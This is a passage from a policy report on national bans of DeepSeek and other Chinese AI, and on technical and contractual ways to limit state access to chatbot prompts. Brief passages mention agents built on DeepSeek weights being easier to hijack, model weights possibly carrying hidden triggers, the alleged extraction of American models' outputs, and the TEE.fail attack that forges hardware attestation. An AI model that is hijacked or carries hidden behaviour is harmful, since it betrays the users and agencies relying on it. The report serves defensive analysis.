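A data protection order usually lists faults that the company can fix, but a ban on security grounds tends to depend on the company's home country. DeepSeek therefore couldn't end such a ban by translating its privacy policy or appointing a representative. The Dutch government, for example, bars civil servants from using DeepSeek's app under a policy on countries with offensive cyber programmes.

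India's finance ministry treated American and Chinese chatbots alike. In February 2025 it asked employees not to use AI tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek for official work, because they could expose confidential documents. Lithuania's data protection inspectorate only advised the public to be careful with DeepSeek.

### American bans have spread from the app to the model

The first American bans mostly concerned DeepSeek's app on government equipment. In February 2025 Virginia banned DeepSeek from state devices and networks, according to Digital Policy Alert. The same month, Inside Global Tech (2025) reported on bills in Georgia and Kansas that would also ban other Chinese AI models from state devices. Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* describes a narrower Senate bill, which applied to the DeepSeek "application" and any successor application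 or service.

The annual defence law that Congress passed in December 2025 went further, banning "any artificial intelligence" developed by DeepSeek from Defence Department systems, according to the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*. This wording covers even models that the department downloads and runs on its own servers. The ban also applies to AI from High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek, and from companies in which High Flyer holds at least 20%. Contractors may not use any of this AI in their work for the department. The defence secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as research and security testing. The same law bars intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek, according to Tech Policy Press.

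The law also covers "successor" AI, a term that Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) warns could be hard to interpret. If an American startup retrained DeepSeek's weights for a military contractor, a court might see the result as a DeepSeek model or as the startup's own.

Freshfields also counts AI from any company based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea as covered. But the section on the Defence Department only requires the secretary to consider issuing guidance against such companies, and contractors must stop using their AI only if the secretary issues it. A contractor using a model from Alibaba should therefore check for guidance before assuming that the model is banned or safe to use.

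The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued civilian agencies an order dated 24 July 2026, which became public in October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", which seems to include an American chatbot built on DeepSeek's weights. Agencies had 60 days to request an exception by showing, for instance, that removal would harm an essential function.

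Agencies may struggle to find everything they have to remove. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes keeping track of third-party products as a major problem. A supplier may not disclose which model it started from, and Christakis reports that 63% of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, are based on Chinese models.

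States have also widened their bans. In January 2026, Texas added Alibaba, Baidu, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Zhipu, StepFun and Baichuan to its list of technologies prohibited for state employees and devices. *Governor Abbott Updates Texas' Prohibited Technologies List* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) names whole companies, several of which publish open-weight models, but doesn't explain whether an agency could run those weights offline. The list also includes the clothing retailer Shein and the battery maker CATL, so it is partly a general list of Chinese companies.

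New York enacted a law in February 2026 that aligns state and local purchasing with federal technology bans, according to LegiList's *A 9456* (2026). Louisiana's September 2025 order covers schools and colleges as well as state agencies. The Vermilion (2025), a student newspaper, reports that the order cites both the risk to data and Chinese propaganda in DeepSeek's answers.

None of these measures stops private companies or individuals from using DeepSeek, except on government equipment or for government work. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) makes this point about the DHS order. The New York Times reported in April 2025 that the Trump administration was discussing whether to bar Americans from DeepSeek's services. More than a year later, the government had not put the company on its main trade blacklist, according to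 Awesome Capital's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026).

### China admits chatbots by licence

China restricts foreign chatbots more thoroughly than any Western country restricts DeepSeek. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public generally has to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. It also has to keep the chatbot's answers within political limits. The regulator can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks Chinese rules.

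By the end of 2024, China's regulator had registered 302 generative AI services. ChatGPT was not among them, and the country's internet filters block it. Foreign companies that want to offer AI features in China therefore look for local partners. Apple, which built ChatGPT into its phones elsewhere, chose Alibaba.

The 2023 rules don't apply to a company that uses AI only internally, so a German carmaker's factory in Shenyang could run a downloaded American model without registering it. The factory would still have to follow China's rules on storing and exporting data. To use an American chatbot over the internet, its staff would also need a lawful connection through the country's internet filters and a provider willing to serve them.

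### Russia has fewer American chatbots to block

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer their chatbots in Russia, so the Russian government has less reason to ban them. It could still ban them under its data storage law, as it did with LinkedIn. Since March 2024, Russia has restricted information about ways around its internet blocks, which makes it harder to learn how to reach a foreign chatbot through a virtual private network (VPN), a service that can hide a user's location.

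Russia has been more welcoming to Chinese AI. In early 2025 President Vladimir Putin told Sberbank, the country's largest bank, to work with Chinese researchers on joint AI projects.

### American developers turn some customers away

OpenAI has never officially offered its services in China. In July 2024 it began blocking developers who connected to its models from China and other unsupported countries. Microsoft continued to sell OpenAI's models to eligible Chinese customers through data centres outside China, so access depended partly on which company a customer bought from.

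In September 2025, Anthropic added an ownership test that excludes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported countries such as China. A Singapore software firm with a Chinese company as its majority owner can't use Claude, even if all its staff and servers are in Singapore. A German manufacturer would also be excluded if a Chinese company took it over.

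Anthropic said that Chinese law could force companies under Chinese control to share data or cooperate with intelligence agencies. European governments make the same argument about Chinese providers, but Anthropic applies it to customers, who might pass on what they learn from its models. A firm with foreign shareholders therefore has to consider whether a provider will accept it, as well as whether it trusts the provider.

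These refusals are hard to enforce. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese AI companies of extracting billions of tokens, or pieces of text, from leading American models since at least late 2024. According to Bot Mutiny, the companies allegedly used the answers to train their own models. If the accusations are true, the restrictions on Chinese customers did not stop these companies from using American models on a large scale.

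### Do bans reduce use?

The best before-and-after evidence on chatbot bans comes from Italy's ban on ChatGPT. Economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians searched more for VPNs and used Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, more often. Many people apparently got around the ban within days.

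That ban covered a popular tool that programmers used at work. Someone with free access to ChatGPT has less reason to get around a ban on DeepSeek, so a DeepSeek ban could be more effective.

Christakis and Raj report that DeepSeek's downloads grew by 960% in the nine months after it released its R1 model in January 2025, the period when regulators were most active. Bans therefore didn't stop its worldwide growth, but the app was new, so the increase started from a small base. The worldwide figure also doesn't show what would have happened in any one country without a ban.

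Christakis and Raj also cite Microsoft estimates of DeepSeek's market share, which was 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, but low in the West. They attribute the low Western share to regulatory friction. We doubt that this is the main reason, because DeepSeek's app stayed in German app stores, yet few of the private AI users in Bitkom's survey used it. Even fewer used Mistral, which no regulator had banned.

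The countries where DeepSeek has its largest shares also lack official access to the main American chatbots. Restrictions on American AI may therefore have helped DeepSeek more than restrictions on DeepSeek have hurt it.

National download figures also can't measure whether a ban on using the app on government devices works, because the ban is meant to keep official documents out of the app. It could succeed without visibly affecting downloads. It could also fail if an official copied a document to a personal phone and pasted it into the app there.

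### The gap between the app and the weights

A ban on the app blocks the most direct way DeepSeek could obtain official data. An app-only ban still allows self-hosting of the model's weights, but this adds little surveillance risk because self-hosted weights send no prompts to DeepSeek.

The security gap is larger, because in the US government's tests, agents using DeepSeek's weights were much easier to hijack than agents using American models. A ban limited to the app would let an agency use such an agent to manage its email.

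Extending a ban to the weights closes that gap but also prohibits uses with little risk, such as sorting old documents on a computer with no internet connection. An agency could deal with many of the remaining dangers by isolating and testing the model. The waivers in the defence law and the exceptions in the DHS order suggest that officials recognise this.

### Cheap precaution or assumed guilt?

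Supporters of bans can argue that governments lose little by avoiding DeepSeek because they can use other chatbots, whereas one leaked document could do lasting damage. They can also argue that governments shouldn't have to wait for proof. If a Chinese agency demanded an official's chats, both the agency and DeepSeek would have to keep the demand secret.

Critics can reply that governments have made little evidence public. Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026), drawing on a BBC report, notes that DHS didn't specify the threats behind its order. The Express Tribune's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026) quotes general warnings from DHS's order that using DeepSeek "may result in the transfer of sensitive data" to China and that the models "may contain malware". Neither warning describes a case in which Chinese agencies obtained an American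 official's chats.

The warning about data is well founded, because DeepSeek acknowledges storing prompts in China, and Chinese law lets agencies demand them. There is less public evidence for the malware warning. The security company Protect AI found no vulnerabilities in the official R1 weights, but found altered versions from other sources that could run harmful code. The official weights could still contain hidden triggers, as could any developer's model.

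Governments have a strong case for keeping the DeepSeek app off official devices, even without proof that Chinese agencies have accessed its data. The case is weaker for a ban that extends to offline models or to the whole population, since most people have no secrets that interest Chinese agencies. A European government that would ban DeepSeek solely because Chinese agencies have the legal power to demand chats also has to explain why it lets officials type confidential material into ChatGPT. American agencies have that power too, though the government could answer that American courts offer more protection or that the United States is an ally.

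## Technical and contractual ways to limit access

A customer who has already chosen a provider, or has no good alternative to an American one, can still limit what a state could get from that provider. The options range from a contract clause to running a model on the customer's own machines.

The table lists these measures roughly from weakest to strongest. It covers only the content of chats, because most of the measures do little to hide who used a service and when.

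| Option | Compelled disclosure | Compelled assistance | Interception | How a buyer can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clauses | May delay it or bring it to light | Little effect | No effect | Read the contract and audit reports |
| Zero retention | Leaves little to hand over | No effect | No effect on live traffic | Check the settings and trust the provider |
| Regional processing | No effect on the provider's home state | No effect on the provider's home state | Changes which networks carry the data | Check the contract and the region settings |
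| Customer-held keys | Protect stored files | Little protection for prompts in use | Protect stolen copies of files | Withdraw the key and see what still opens |
| Sovereign cloud with local owners | Blocks most direct foreign orders | Blocks most direct foreign orders | Little effect | Check the owners and the certificate |
| Confidential computing | Leaves the host with unreadable data | Makes secret copying much harder | Strong protection | Verify the hardware's signed proof |
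| Self-hosting | Sends the order to the customer | Sends the order to the customer | Depends on the customer's own security | Inspect the system directly |

### Contract clauses

Large customers can negotiate what a provider must do when a government asks for their data. Baker Donelson's *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty*, a law firm's guide for buyers, suggests asking whether the provider has to notify the customer and challenge overly broad demands. It also recommends terms on audits and on the customer's right to approve new subcontractors. The firm warns that promises in press releases and sales material aren't enforceable, and that a commitment is worth less if the provider can change it without the customer's agreement.

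Notice clauses are most useful against ordinary police demands. If American prosecutors want a Munich chemicals firm's files, the clause gives the firm's lawyers a chance to object before the provider hands anything over. But no clause can override a gag order or a Section 702 directive. The firm also can't tell whether the provider kept its promise in a case the firm never heard about. It should at least ask for a clause requiring the provider to notify it as soon as any secrecy order ends.

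### Zero retention has exceptions

When businesses connect their own software to OpenAI's models, OpenAI by default keeps prompts and answers in logs for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Approved customers can get zero retention, which keeps their content out of these logs, so a legal order for their past chats should produce very little.

OpenAI stores some data even with zero retention switched on. If the customer's software uses OpenAI's tools for saved conversations, uploaded files or agents, OpenAI may keep that data until the customer deletes it. Encrypted working data from a prompt can stay on the machine that ran the model for up to 24 hours. OpenAI also keeps images that its scanners flag as possible child sexual abuse material.

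OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models after giving written notice. In one version of this arrangement, it stores the content in encrypted logs that no person reviews "unless required by applicable law". A government order could fall under that exception.

The New York Times case showed why it is safer for a provider never to store data than to promise to delete it. The Decoder reported that the order to preserve chats also covered business customers who used OpenAI's developer interface without a zero-retention agreement. Those customers lost their 30-day deletion because of a dispute they were not part of.

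Zero retention has become harder to get for the most capable models. Since June, Anthropic has required 30 days' storage for some of its models. According to its *Covered Models*, eligible firms can for now still use its Fable models with zero retention in their own internal applications. The company plans to replace this option with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system it is introducing in phases.

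Under the new system, a bank could keep the records in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that automated systems would scan recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen login details, and warn the bank. No Anthropic employee would need to read the chats. OpenAI's similar system, Private Safety Processing, sends the company only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

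Both systems create records that true zero retention would avoid, but the customer controls those records. Prosecutors who wanted them would have to go to the bank or the cloud company hosting its account. That company is often American, so it matters whether the bank alone holds the encryption keys.

Zero retention doesn't prevent a government from compelling the provider to assist with surveillance, because prompts still reach the provider in readable form. A buyer can check its own settings and which features its software uses, but has to trust the provider and its auditors about what happens on the servers.

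### Regional processing

A provider can store data in one country and run the model in another. OpenAI offers business customers storage in ten regions but guarantees processing in only three of them: the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. A British hospital that chose to store its data in the United Kingdom might therefore have its prompts processed abroad.

OpenAI's guarantee covers only content, even in the European region, so the company may keep account details, billing information and usage statistics elsewhere. It charges 10% more for regional service on eligible models released since 5 March 2026.

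Regional processing can help a firm comply with rules on transferring data, but it doesn't block an American order to an American provider. At the French Senate hearing in June 2025, Pierre Lagarde, Microsoft's technical director for the public sector, testified that under a contractual guarantee, European customers' data had not left the EU since January of that year, even during processing. His colleague Anton Carniaux told the same hearing that he couldn't guarantee American authorities wouldn't obtain the data, according to PPC Land.

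The risk of interception depends on the route prompts take. If they no longer cross the Atlantic, fewer networks carry them, but American agencies have more legal freedom to intercept data in Europe than in the United States.

### Customer-held keys protect files better than prompts

Providers normally encrypt the files they store, but a provider that also holds the key can decrypt them when it receives an order. A customer can prevent this by keeping the key on a device in its own building. The provider's software must then contact that device each time it opens a file. If a court orders the provider to copy its disks, the provider can hand over only encrypted data.

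A model can't work on scrambled data, however. Suppose a lawyer at the Munich firm asks a chatbot to compare two contracts stored under the firm's key. The firm's device unlocks the files, and the provider's software then has a readable copy of both, along with the question and the answer. An order for compelled assistance could make the provider copy them at that moment, though the key would still protect the thousands of contracts nobody has opened.

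Buyers also have to distinguish encryption keys they hold from keys they only manage. In many services, the customer can replace or withdraw a key, but the key is stored in the cloud provider's system. *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* (Richard, 2025), a report for the French Senate, cites this as a reason France's cybersecurity agency considers encryption alone insufficient against foreign laws.

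Microsoft's External Key Management lets European customers keep encryption keys on their own hardware, according to Baker Donelson. Anthropic offers eligible organisations customer-managed keys and logs of access to their data. Amazon told French members of parliament that its customers can store keys with outside companies such as Thales. A French key holder is harder for American prosecutors to compel than Amazon, though the French authorities could still order it to help.

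A buyer that controls the encryption key can test the arrangement by withdrawing the provider's access to the key for a set of trial files. If the provider can still open the files after any temporary copies expire, it has another way to access them. The buyer also needs a secure backup of the key, because losing the only copy would mean losing the files.

### What a sovereign cloud changes

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell "sovereign" clouds, but the arrangements differ. In some, an American company restricts its own staff and systems. In others, a European company owns and runs the service with American software.

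Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in January 2026, is the first kind. Amazon says it is separate from the company's other infrastructure, that only European staff run it, and that it could keep operating if Europe were cut off from the rest of the world. Chavez adds that the operators must now live in the EU and will eventually have to be EU citizens. But Amazon still owns the business, so it remains exposed to American orders.

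Microsoft's Data Guardian feature allows only staff who live in Europe to access systems remotely. Microsoft has also promised to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use if the company had to stop serving the region. In France, the telecoms company Orange and the consultancy Capgemini own a separate service called Bleu, which runs Microsoft's software. Microsoft says it has no shares in Bleu and no control over its operations.

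Google's options include software controls on its own cloud, services from the Thales-controlled company S3NS, and systems that run with no connection to Google. Google has an observer at S3NS who cannot vote on or veto decisions.

### The vendors' answers under oath

The Senate hearing is a useful test of these offers. *Not sovereign*, from heise online, reports that senators were asking about data Microsoft handles through UGAP, the central buyer for French public bodies such as schools and town halls. Carniaux declined to give a guarantee and said that Microsoft's contracts commit it to resisting requests that are not well founded, which implies that it would comply with valid ones.

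In May 2026 a committee of the French National Assembly questioned all three companies under oath about American orders. Its chairman, Philippe Latombe, is challenging the EU's data agreement with the United States. *Compte rendu n° 44* (Assemblée nationale, 2026) records the companies' answers.

Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, said the company cannot supply data when the customer holds the encryption keys or uses confidential computing, or when the data is in a cloud with France's SecNumCloud certificate. Members then asked whether Microsoft would be legally obliged to hand over data it could reach if its appeals failed. She didn't answer yes or no. She said Microsoft had never handed over a European public administration's data and had done so for one private company in the past three years.

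Amazon's representative called the question hypothetical. He said Amazon had never given the American government data belonging to a business or government outside the United States, even in response to secret requests. Latombe doubted that Amazon could give an exact count if the requests were secret. Google's representative said his company obeys judges in every country where it operates, and that American law prevents it from discussing intelligence requests beyond the broad ranges it publishes.

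The committee's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, took the missing answers as a yes. That seems right to us, because neither company claimed that American law lets it refuse a valid order. De Bilbao's three exceptions are all cases in which Microsoft can't read the data, and none of them gives it a legal right to refuse.

An American-owned sovereign cloud limits access only as well as its technical barriers do. Amazon relies on Nitro, a hardware system that it says prevents its operators from reading customers' data. Amazon designs and updates Nitro itself, so a buyer should ask who outside the company has verified that claim, and whether it covers the AI service as well as the servers it runs on.

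Bleu and S3NS offer more protection against American demands because neither has an American parent. An American order to Microsoft or Google shouldn't give the authorities access to Bleu or S3NS customers' files, unless the American company could obtain them through a software update or a support request. However, both services' French owners remain under French law, so neither service would protect a French company from its own police. Google told the committee that it receives about 15,000 requests a year from French authorities and answers 80% of them.

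Local ownership doesn't end the risk of a cut-off. At the Senate hearing, Microsoft acknowledged that losing the American technical links would affect Bleu.

Richard reports that SecNumCloud services also cost 25% to 40% more than the same provider's uncertified ones. Buyers should check what the certificate covers. S3NS's certificate covers its computing infrastructure and development platforms but not ready-made software, so a chatbot that another company sells on S3NS isn't automatically certified.

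### How confidential computing handles one prompt

Confidential computing is meant to protect data while a model is processing it, which customer-held keys can't do. If the man with headaches used a chatbot built this way, his message would go through five steps.

1. **Sealing.** The server starts the model in a protected area of the machine, whose contents the processor hides from everything outside it. An administrator can switch the area off but shouldn't be able to look inside. The graphics chip that does most of the model's calculations has a similar protected mode.
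2. **Attestation.** The man's app asks the server to prove what it is running. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key tied to the chip. The app checks that the signature belongs to a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches the software the provider has published. If either check fails, the app sends nothing.
3. **Key release.** The signed proof includes a public key created inside the protected area. The app uses it to set up an encrypted connection that ends there, so other programs on the server can't read the message. A business can also have its own key server release the key to its stored files only after checking the proof.
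4. **Processing.** Software in the protected area decrypts the message and sends it to the graphics chip over an encrypted link. The model writes its answer, which the software encrypts before it leaves.
5. **Deletion.** The software discards the message, the answer and the temporary keys. The chip doesn't force it to do this. The man's assurance comes from the second step, because an outside expert can read the published code and confirm that it doesn't save chats or send them elsewhere.

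If police order the company that owns the server to hand over the conversation, the company has only encrypted data to give them. An order to copy future chats is also harder to carry out, because the company would have to change the software. That would change the software's fingerprint, and the man's app would refuse to connect.

This protection can fail if the same company supplies the app, because a state might order it to send the man a version that skips the check. A website is especially exposed, because the provider can send the browser different code on each visit. A business that writes its own app and runs the check itself is safer.

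The buyer should also ask whom the server's sealed area keeps out. If the model developer's software runs inside it and saves prompts, the developer can read them even though the cloud company can't. The server also still needs the user's IP address to return the answer, so someone can record that address and the time of the request.

Providers are still working out how to update sealed systems and investigate misuse without opening them to staff. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads an OpenAI team building such infrastructure, lists software updates, incidents and users' appeals among the challenges.

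### What it costs and how attackers have broken it

Running a model in confidential mode slows it down by an amount that depends on the chip, the settings and how speed is measured. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) found in *Confidential LLM Inference* that Nvidia's H100 chips processed 4–8% less text in this mode. The loss shrank when the chip handled more requests at once or longer ones. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes the same pattern on the newer H200.

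Confidential GPU inference may make users wait noticeably longer even if total output falls only slightly. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), delays rose by about 21% for a small Mistral model and by 27–30% for Qwen3-30B, a larger Chinese model.

Asad and Grunseid (2026) report in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that Nvidia's more recent B200 chips can lose as little as 1–3% of their output, compared with 30–40% under standard software settings. Both work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from a low figure, but their result for standard settings is also the worst in the four papers. A buyer should therefore ask for measurements on the system it will use. Speed alone no longer seems a good reason to reject the technology.

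Its security depends on the hardware, and researchers have broken the hardware's protections several times. In October 2025, an American team published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory chips, recorded the encrypted traffic, and worked out secret keys that Intel processors use for attestation. An attacker with such a key can forge the proof in the second step and make an unprotected machine look protected. The team showed that this could also defeat the protection on Nvidia's graphics chips. On AMD processors, they recovered signing keys from encryption software running inside the protected area, but not the attestation keys.

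An attacker needs physical access to the server to do this, so the method alone wouldn't work for a remote hacker. But the company that runs the data centre has that access, and a state might be able to make it cooperate. Intel and AMD say their products aren't designed to stop physical attacks of this kind.

Confidential computing also requires customers to trust the chipmakers, and Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American. No public case shows a state forcing one of them to help forge a proof. For a Munich firm that wants to keep its chats from ordinary American warrants, confidential computing is a strong defence. A defence ministry that expects a determined intelligence agency to target it should also control the building where the servers are.

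### Running the model yourself

An organisation that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own hardware doesn't need an AI provider. No outside company receives the prompts, so a state that wants them has to order the organisation to produce them, search its premises or break into its systems. The organisation will usually know about an order and can contest it.

Self-hosting gives an organisation little protection from the state where it is based. If a firm in Lyon keeps five years of employees' chats on its own server, French police can seize the server and read every chat, so the firm still needs a deletion policy.

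Running an open-weight model protects a firm less on rented hardware than on its own. The cloud company that runs the machine may be able to read its memory, so that company's jurisdiction matters too. Using confidential computing on the rented servers reduces this risk without requiring the firm to buy its own chips.

Buyers can check a self-hosted system more easily than any other. They can disconnect it from the internet and see whether it still works, then reconnect it and record any data it tries to send. Individuals can do the same with a small model on a laptop, though it will be far less capable than a leading chatbot.

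### The price in capability

The best models aren't available to download. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind.

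Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. On its index of overall capability, that gap is about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Such averages may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that they were 4–6 months behind on tests with public questions but 8–10 months behind on tests with secret questions. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. A buyer should therefore compare models on tasks from its own work, which no developer has seen.

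A firm that insists on a European open-weight model has fewer choices. The Next Web reported that the French developer Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in October 2026. The best open-weight model from any country is three months behind the leading models, so a European one must be at least that far behind.

The gap in model quality matters more for some work than for others. An insurer that uses AI to sort letters or summarise claims may not notice it. A software company that gives an AI agent a day's worth of programming could lose far more from a weaker model than it gains in privacy.

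The strongest open models also need a lot of hardware. If each of Large 4's trillion parameters takes one byte, the weights alone fill about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the firm would need at least 13 of them just to hold the weights. Compressing the weights reduces that number but sometimes lowers the quality of the output. Many small firms would have to use a smaller model and accept a wider gap in capability.

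### The security burden

A firm that runs its own model also takes over the provider's security work. It has to install updates, control who can log in, protect stored chats and backups, and detect intruders. If it does this badly, the firm may keep its data from American prosecutors but expose it to criminals and foreign intelligence agencies, which can break in without a legal order.

Basic mistakes in self-hosting are common. In September 2025 the security company Cisco Talos reported that more than 1,100 servers running Ollama, a popular program for self-hosting models, were reachable by anyone on the internet. About a fifth of them had models that strangers could use.

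At the National Assembly hearing, Amazon's representative argued that cloud customers get a level of security they couldn't achieve alone. Amazon has a commercial interest in this claim, but it is probably true of a law firm with 20 employees and no security specialist. Such a firm might be safer overall with an outside provider that offers zero retention than with a neglected server in the office. A bank or ministry that already runs its own data centre has less to learn about hosting a model itself, though it still has to isolate and test the model in case the weights contain hidden behaviour.

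## Three choices worked through

The three customers below are invented, but their problems are realistic. Each names the state it fears most, identifies the companies that could read its prompts, rules out options the law forbids, compares three arrangements and picks one.

### A journalist who fears her own police

A reporter in an EU country is investigating payments to officials in the interior ministry. She uses a chatbot to summarise leaked documents and prepare interviews. She fears her own state, because its police can search her home, arrest her and go after her sources.

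She has been using ChatGPT, so OpenAI's Irish company is responsible for her chats. Since August, the police in her country have been able to send that company an e-Evidence order, and they don't have to notify Ireland in a domestic case like hers. A Swiss provider with the new permit could also answer the police directly, so she gains little by moving from one European provider to another.

No law in her country prohibits the arrangements she is considering. Even in Italy, she could run DeepSeek's published weights, because the Italian order covers what DeepSeek itself does with people's data.

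Her first option, keeping an ordinary chatbot and deleting chats quickly, is cheap. Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* lists an individual Claude subscription at $20 a month, or $17 if she pays for a year. But her bank card would put her name on the account, and deleted chats can stay on the provider's servers for 30 days.

The second choice is a sealed service such as Confer. An order for her chats should produce nothing readable, though the company might still know when she connected and from where. The service also wouldn't protect her chats if the police took her phone while it was unlocked.

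The third choice is to run a model on her own laptop. Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, a guide to running that model at home, says a heavily compressed version works on a MacBook with 128 GB of memory. Compression changes some answers, and even a slightly larger version picked the same next token as the original only 88.2% of the time. Most reporters don't own such a laptop and would have to use a much smaller model.

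She uses the laptop for anything a source gave her, and the sealed service for background questions that name nobody. The police can still seize the laptop, but she will know they have it, and her newspaper's lawyers can object. She encrypts the disk and turns off the chat history. She also keeps her sources' real names out of both systems, which protects them better than any choice of provider.

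Her most likely mistake is to install an app advertised as "private AI" a month later, when the laptop feels slow. The app belongs to a reseller that sends prompts to whichever model is cheapest that week. A provider can easily change the model behind a name. DeepSeek (2026) announced that from 14 September it would send all requests for its V4-Pro model to V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek told its customers, but a reseller might not, and a reseller's switch could also send her prompts to a different company in a different country. The visible warning signs are a reseller that won't name the current model, a new company on its list of suppliers, or a sudden change in how the app answers the same question.

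### An engineering firm with designs to protect

A German company with 400 employees makes industrial compressors. It could lose years of sales if a design were stolen. It fears China most because its strongest competitors are Chinese and Chinese law lets intelligence agencies work for economic ends.

The firm rules out providers that Chinese agencies can compel, including any whose staff in China can open customers' files. Chinese agencies would have to break into the remaining providers, so a provider's security matters more than whether it is American, French or German. American agencies could demand the firm's designs but are not allowed to steal them for American rivals. French economic intelligence is less of a worry because the firm has no French competitor.

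The law bars the firm from sending some files to outside services. If a compressor has military uses, the firm may need an export licence before it sends the design to a server outside the EU. Some customers also forbid the firm by contract from sharing their specifications with anyone. For personal data, the firm needs a data protection agreement with the provider.

It then compares metered access to Claude Opus 5.5, metered access to Mistral Large 4, and an open-weight model on eight rented graphics chips (GPUs) at a German data centre. With metered access, the customer pays for the text it sends and receives, measured in tokens.

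### What the firm would pay

Eight chips running all year use 8 × 8,760 = 70,080 GPU-hours. At $2.35 an hour that costs about $165,000, or $412 per employee, before staff and backup.

That price is out of date. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts the rate for one-year contracts on Nvidia's H100 chip at $2.35 in March 2026, up from $1.70 the previous October. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that the H100 rate was $2.95 by 28 November. At that price the firm would pay about $207,000, or $517 per employee.

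Quotes vary a good deal. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the median advertised price at $3.53. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated that month, put Amazon's prepaid rate at $5.97. The firm might also struggle to find a provider. In the spring, SemiAnalysis reported that some large providers had stopped renting out single servers, and this firm needs only one.

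The choice of model matters even more than the hourly rate. Unsloth estimates that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs about 305 GB of memory in a lightly compressed form, so it would fit on eight H100s, which have 640 GB. The firm would still have to test whether they could serve hundreds of employees fast enough. The licence allows commercial use (Franzen, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, 2026). If the firm insisted on a European model, it would need newer chips. KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that the standard version of that model takes eight B300s, which would cost about $760,000 a year at November's rate of $10.85 an hour each.

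Subscriptions look cheaper, but the firm is too big for the cheapest ones. ChatGPT Business, which OpenAI describes as for teams of 2–200 employees, costs $20 a seat per month on an annual plan. OpenAI publishes no price for ChatGPT Enterprise, but Coworker, a software vendor, says buyers report paying $45–75 a seat. Anthropic's enterprise plan cost $20 a seat plus metered usage in August, according to ChangeRadar's price tracker, *Claude · Anthropic*. Mistral lists its team plan at $24.99 before tax.

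To estimate metered costs, suppose each employee sends 2 million tokens a month, or about 3,000 pages, and receives 500,000. The tokens sent include attached documents and earlier messages, which the software resends with each new question. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* lists that model at $4 per million tokens sent and $20 per million received. KIberblick lists Large 4 at $0.70 and $2.10.

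| Arrangement for 400 people | Cost per year | Per employee |
|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s at the March price | $165,000 | $412 |
| Eight H100s at the late November price | $207,000 | $517 |
| Eight B300s at the late November price | $760,000 | $1,901 |
| ChatGPT Enterprise, at reported prices | $216,000–360,000 | $540–900 |
| Claude Enterprise | $96,000 plus usage | $240 plus usage |
| Mistral's team plan | $120,000 | $300 |
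| Metered Claude Opus 5.5 | $86,000 | $216 |
| Metered Mistral Large 4 | $12,000 | $29 |

Metered access is cheaper at this level of use partly because rented chips cost the same at night and at weekends. A firm that works 2,000 hours a year leaves them idle for more than three-quarters of the time it pays for. But if AI agents raised consumption tenfold, Opus would cost $864,000, far more than the rented H100s. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5* lists prices for that smaller model at half those of Opus, so the firm could use it for routine jobs.

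Large 4 is cheap, but it is a weaker model. It scores 26 on Artificial Analysis' general capability index, compared with 32 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 58 for Opus 5.5. In blind comparisons that Mistral itself published, graders preferred Opus's coding answers to Large 4's on 78% of prompts.

### Putting numbers on the risk

The firm can estimate the expected yearly loss from each harm by multiplying the harm's cost by its yearly probability, then add that loss to the bill. Every probability and loss below is an assumption chosen to show the method.

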